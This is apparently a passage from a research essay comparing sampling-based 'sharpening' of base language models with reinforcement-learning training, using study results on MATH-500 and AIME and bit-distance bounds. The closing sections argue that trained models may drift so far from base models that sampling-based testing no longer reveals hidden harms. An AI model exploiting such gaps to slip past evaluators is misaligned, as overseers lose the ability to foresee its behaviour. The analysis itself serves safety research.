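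Sharpening can only amplify a model's existing preferences, as the corridor shows. With α = 4, a walker who turns correctly 90% of the time reaches the exit in more than 99% of attempts instead of 1.5%, because the correct route was already the most likely one. If the walker turns correctly only 45% of the time, sharpening reduces that rate to 31%. If every turn is a fair coin flip, all routes are equally likely and sharpening changes nothing. Reinforcement learning has a checker, so it could improve both the 45% walker and the coin-flip walker once some attempts succeeded.

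Two papers make the sampler more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with many parallel drafts, and reports about the same accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. With more attempts, its results improve as much as the original sampler's, while models trained by reinforcement learning stop improving. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) finds that sharpening matters mainly at a few points where the model's next word is uncertain, so its sampler rewrites from around those points instead of from random ones.

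A test on harder problems was much less favorable to sharpening. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used newer small models and trained them by reinforcement learning themselves. On MATH-500, sharpening raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with sharpening and 23.1% after training. On the 2025 AIME problems, sharpening helped, but no more than always choosing the most likely next token.

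Sharpening didn't increase the range of solvable problems on MATH-500 either: with eight attempts per problem, it solved 400 of the 500, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. Part of its trouble on AIME came from long answers. Zhang and colleagues capped all answers at 8,192 tokens, and more than a fifth of the sharpened ones contained no final answer, almost twice the share for ordinary sampling. A longer limit or a better sampler might narrow the gap. Still, their results suggest that Karan and Du's finding depends on problems where the base model already tends to prefer a correct answer.

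### One token in 25

To find the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write answers, but inserted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models ranked different next tokens highest. The base model sampled all other tokens as usual. The insertions affected only about 4% of tokens, but on 120 AIME problems they raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

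The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing only this first word on the base model raised its success rate to 13.2%. Inserting the base model's own most likely token at the later points where the two models differed brought it to only 14.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the particular token choices learned in training.

From these figures we can also estimate that the mixed procedure is at least 249 bits from the base model. Its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 249 were insertions. At each of these points the base model gave another token a higher probability, so the inserted token's probability was at most one half, and each insertion adds at least one bit to the distance. By the rule for importance sampling, imitating the procedure with weighted samples from the base model would take something like 2^249 draws.

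Yet the base model solves 30% of the same problems within 16 attempts, though it would practically never reach the answers the way the trained model does. Whether training reaches what sampling could not therefore depends on whether we count correct answers or the way the model gets to them.

This also weakens an argument by Yue and colleagues. They found that the trained model's answers were quite predictable under the base model, and concluded that the base model could easily have written them. Their measure, perplexity, is based on the *average* log-probability per token, so 249 extra bits spread over 6,217 tokens raise it by only about 3%. They also checked only two problems, with 16 answers from the trained model for each. Predictable text is therefore weak evidence that the base model would have made the same decisions.

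At 256 attempts, the mixed procedure solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues describe may therefore be a side effect of current training methods rather than a requirement for better answers. But the procedure runs two models at every step, and Zhang and colleagues offer it as a way to study the gain, not as a practical replacement for training.

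### What a thousand attempts can show

If a base model fails 1,024 times at a problem that the trained model solves, we can be 95% confident that a success takes at least 8.4 bits, but the failures put no upper limit on the figure. Such experiments can therefore show that a success was within reach of sampling, but not that it was out of reach. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that even random tokens would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts.

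Importance sampling with the trained model as the proposal can estimate the base model's chance of success, but only if the trained model also produces the kinds of answers with which the base model would succeed. In the AIME experiment, the trained model almost always starts with "Alright", while the base model starts almost every attempt differently. The estimate would therefore miss most of the ways the base model could succeed, and would usually be far too low.

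The tested models also differ greatly from current frontier systems. The largest in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the newest study uses models with 3 to 8 billion. They were trained on short, single-response exercises with known answers. Frontier developers use much larger models and much more reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that repeated interaction with an environment may lead to new abilities, because it gives a model experience that its original training data doesn't contain. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the comparison requires access to the model from before reinforcement learning.

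### What follows for the choice between sampling and training

If training only makes rare successes common, a developer still has to find those successes through the heavy sampling that strong conditioning requires. This is somewhat reassuring for safety, because testers could discover what training might bring out by taking many samples from the base model. But an action that testers see once in 1,000 samples could become the model's usual behavior after training.

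Learned reward models add a similar cost in human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons between answers and a budget of K nats. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

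where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the current prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit, and doubling the number of comparisons adds at most one usable bit. With p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support about 19 bits, while 40 bits would take about 550 billion.

The model assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it, so a reward model that generalizes well could beat the limit. Even so, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results of experiments that used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

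If training can reach successes that sampling would never find, a developer can get the 40 bits, but sampling the base model no longer gives any warning of what the trained model will do. The evidence that training goes beyond sampling is stronger for how a model goes about a task than for the results it gets. This is still a safety problem because the harms that a score leaves out may depend on how the model goes about the task.

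If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, conditioning on a correct answer takes 3.3 bits and can make any hidden harm at most 10 times as likely. The mixed procedure solved the AIME problems less than a fifth of the time, but it was at least 249 bits from the base model, so some answers became at least 2^249 times as likely. That factor is too large to give a useful bound on harm. A model trained to produce a correct answer may therefore have lost the protection that mild conditioning offers, even when sampling would have found that answer easily.

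Training doesn't always move a model so much further than the condition requires. Gui and colleagues came close to the win rate of best-of-8 with few side effects, because they trained the model to match a distribution near the original. But their target was less than two bits away from it, and nobody in these experiments tried the same method for a success as rare as reaching the corridor's exit.
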